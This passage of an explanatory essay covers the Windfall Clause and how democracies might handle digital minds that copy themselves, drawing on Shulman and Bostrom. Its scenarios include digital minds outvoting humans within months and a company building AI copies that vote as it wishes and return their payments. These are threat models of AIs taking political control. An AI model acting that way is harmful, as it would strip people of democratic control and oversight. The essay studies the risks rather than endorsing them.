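A company with profits of $200 billion would owe only $1 billion. It would owe $809 billion if its profits were $5 trillion, about $100 for every person alive and more than four times all the foreign aid given in 2025.

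Signing would cost a company little while such profits seemed unlikely. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $5 trillion in a year, the promise's expected cost for that year would be about $0.8 billion. At a one-in-ten chance, it would be about $81 billion. Signing was therefore cheapest around the time O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed the clause, and advances in AI since then have raised the expected cost.

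No leading AI company appears to have signed. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and said anything beyond that would go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limits when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. The non-profit still gains if the company does, but it shares most of its directors with the company and chooses where the money goes. Anthropic's founders have made a generous pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but it binds only them.

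OpenAI and Bernie Sanders each proposed a national public fund in 2026. These funds are more likely to become law than a global promise because the people who would receive the money can vote for them, but the nurse in Nairobi would get nothing from either. She would also have trouble enforcing a Windfall Clause, because someone would have to sue a company with trillions of dollars, in a country where she can't vote and whose government might prefer to tax the profits itself.

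### When most minds are artificial

Foreigners can lose money and safety when they are excluded from the electorate. Humans could lose control of the government if digital minds were allowed to vote. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that nearly all the minds in the world Shulman describes would be artificial. If those minds have moral standing, a government accountable only to humans would be accountable to a tiny minority of the minds whose interests matter.

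Shulman thinks many future AI systems will have desires, and that their lives may go well or badly. He would ban forcing them to work and creating minds that wish they had never existed. But in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out a problem with treating them as equal citizens. Ordinary democratic principles would give a large enough majority of digital minds control over public spending and property.

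Such a majority could arrive quickly. Suppose a democracy covering the whole world gives the vote to one million digital minds, and each makes one copy of itself every month. After *n* months there are

1 million × 2ⁿ

of them. After nine months there are 512 million, more than the population of the United States. After 13 months there are about 8.2 billion, enough to outvote eight billion people. After 20 months humans make up less than 1 percent of the electorate. Power might not slow this down much. If each copy ran on 20 watts, as Shulman supposes, 8.2 billion of them would use only about 5 percent of the electricity the world now generates, although today's computers are far less efficient.

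Equal payments would fail for the same reason. If a trillion digital minds joined the scheme, a country of 340 million people that paid everyone $1.5 million a year would have to cut the payment to about $510, which is too little for a human to live on. A digital mind that needed only about $20 worth of electricity a year could spend the rest on copying itself. The minds that copied themselves most would soon be the majority of the population, and the payment would keep falling.

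The copies might not vote in their own interests. Shulman notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that a company could design an AI system to vote as the company wished and to send back every dollar it received. If solved alignment means obedience to an operator, AI systems would normally behave this way, and giving a million copies the vote would give their operator a million votes.

### Who gets a vote, and how many

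Denying digital minds the vote would stop companies from creating enough of them to form a majority, and it would be easy to administer. But if a digital mind thinks and feels just as a person does, it is hard to justify excluding it because of what it is made of. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileging humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Children cannot vote either, but other people protect them. Digital minds might have less devoted guardians. Shulman cites a poll by the Sentience Institute, a research group, in which about 84 percent of respondents said that AI should be subservient to humanity and about 75 percent said that nobody should torture it. He compares this to public attitudes towards animal cruelty, which most people oppose but governments put few police resources into preventing.

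A country could instead cap the number of votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with them, so that a mind and its 999 copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. Nobody could then gain voting power by copying themselves. But the copies would start to differ as soon as they were made, and one that came to disagree with all the others would have almost no say, even though it never chose to be a copy.

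Reserving a fixed number of seats for digital minds would give them representation that would not grow as they were copied. Democracies accept some unequal representation. Wyoming elects as many US senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. But a fixed allocation can also keep a group weak. New Zealand created four parliamentary seats for Māori in 1867, when their population would have justified about 15, and left the total at four until the 1990s.

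Both caps and equal votes require someone to decide what counts as one voter. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's proposals as too anthropomorphic, because they adapt human rights to beings that the concepts behind those rights may not fit. If a thousand identical copies of a digital mind run for an hour and then stop, it is unclear whether a thousand citizens have lived and died. Bostrom and Shulman partly anticipate this problem by suggesting that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively.

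Limits on copying would let each digital mind keep a full vote. A government could issue a quota of permits, or require whoever makes a mind to deposit enough money to support it. The deposit would protect the welfare budget but not elections, because a rich company could pay it for a billion minds. A quota would protect both, but it would restrict reproduction in a way most people would find intolerable if it applied to them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that human societies would surely restrict reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

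Enforcing a quota would be intrusive, since anyone with enough hardware could make copies in secret. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor private computers, perhaps with a digital inspector that forgot everything it saw except evidence of a crime. They would also allow governments to limit the political power of illegal copies. This would remove the reward for making them, but it would penalise the copies for what their maker did. A country with a strict quota might also fall behind one that let its companies copy workers without limit.

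A quota combined with votes seems the least bad of these rules for a human majority that wants to stay secure without denying digital minds good lives. But it depends on the country controlling the hardware and keeping companies from choosing how their creations vote. If the country failed at either, it would have to fall back on caps.

Humans could also secure an income that doesn't depend on their votes. Shulman suggests giving the existing population an endowment that no later government could tax away. He and Bostrom think humans could accept a very small share of a very large total. If 99.99 percent of resources went to digital minds and total output grew a millionfold, the remaining 0.01 percent would be a hundred times what the world produces today.

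The endowment would have to last a long time by the standards of digital minds. If they thought a million times faster than people, one calendar year would feel to them like a million years. To keep the arrangement stable, its designers might create minds that wanted to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about this because humans would have built the minds' consent into them, and many people would object to parents who engineered their children's loyalties in the same way.

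Humans would still have to divide their 0.01 percent among themselves. Bostrom and Shulman want everyone to have access to at least a "fantastically good life". But the governments and companies that create the first digital minds will decide which humans those minds are loyal to, and the nurse in Nairobi cannot vote in any of them.
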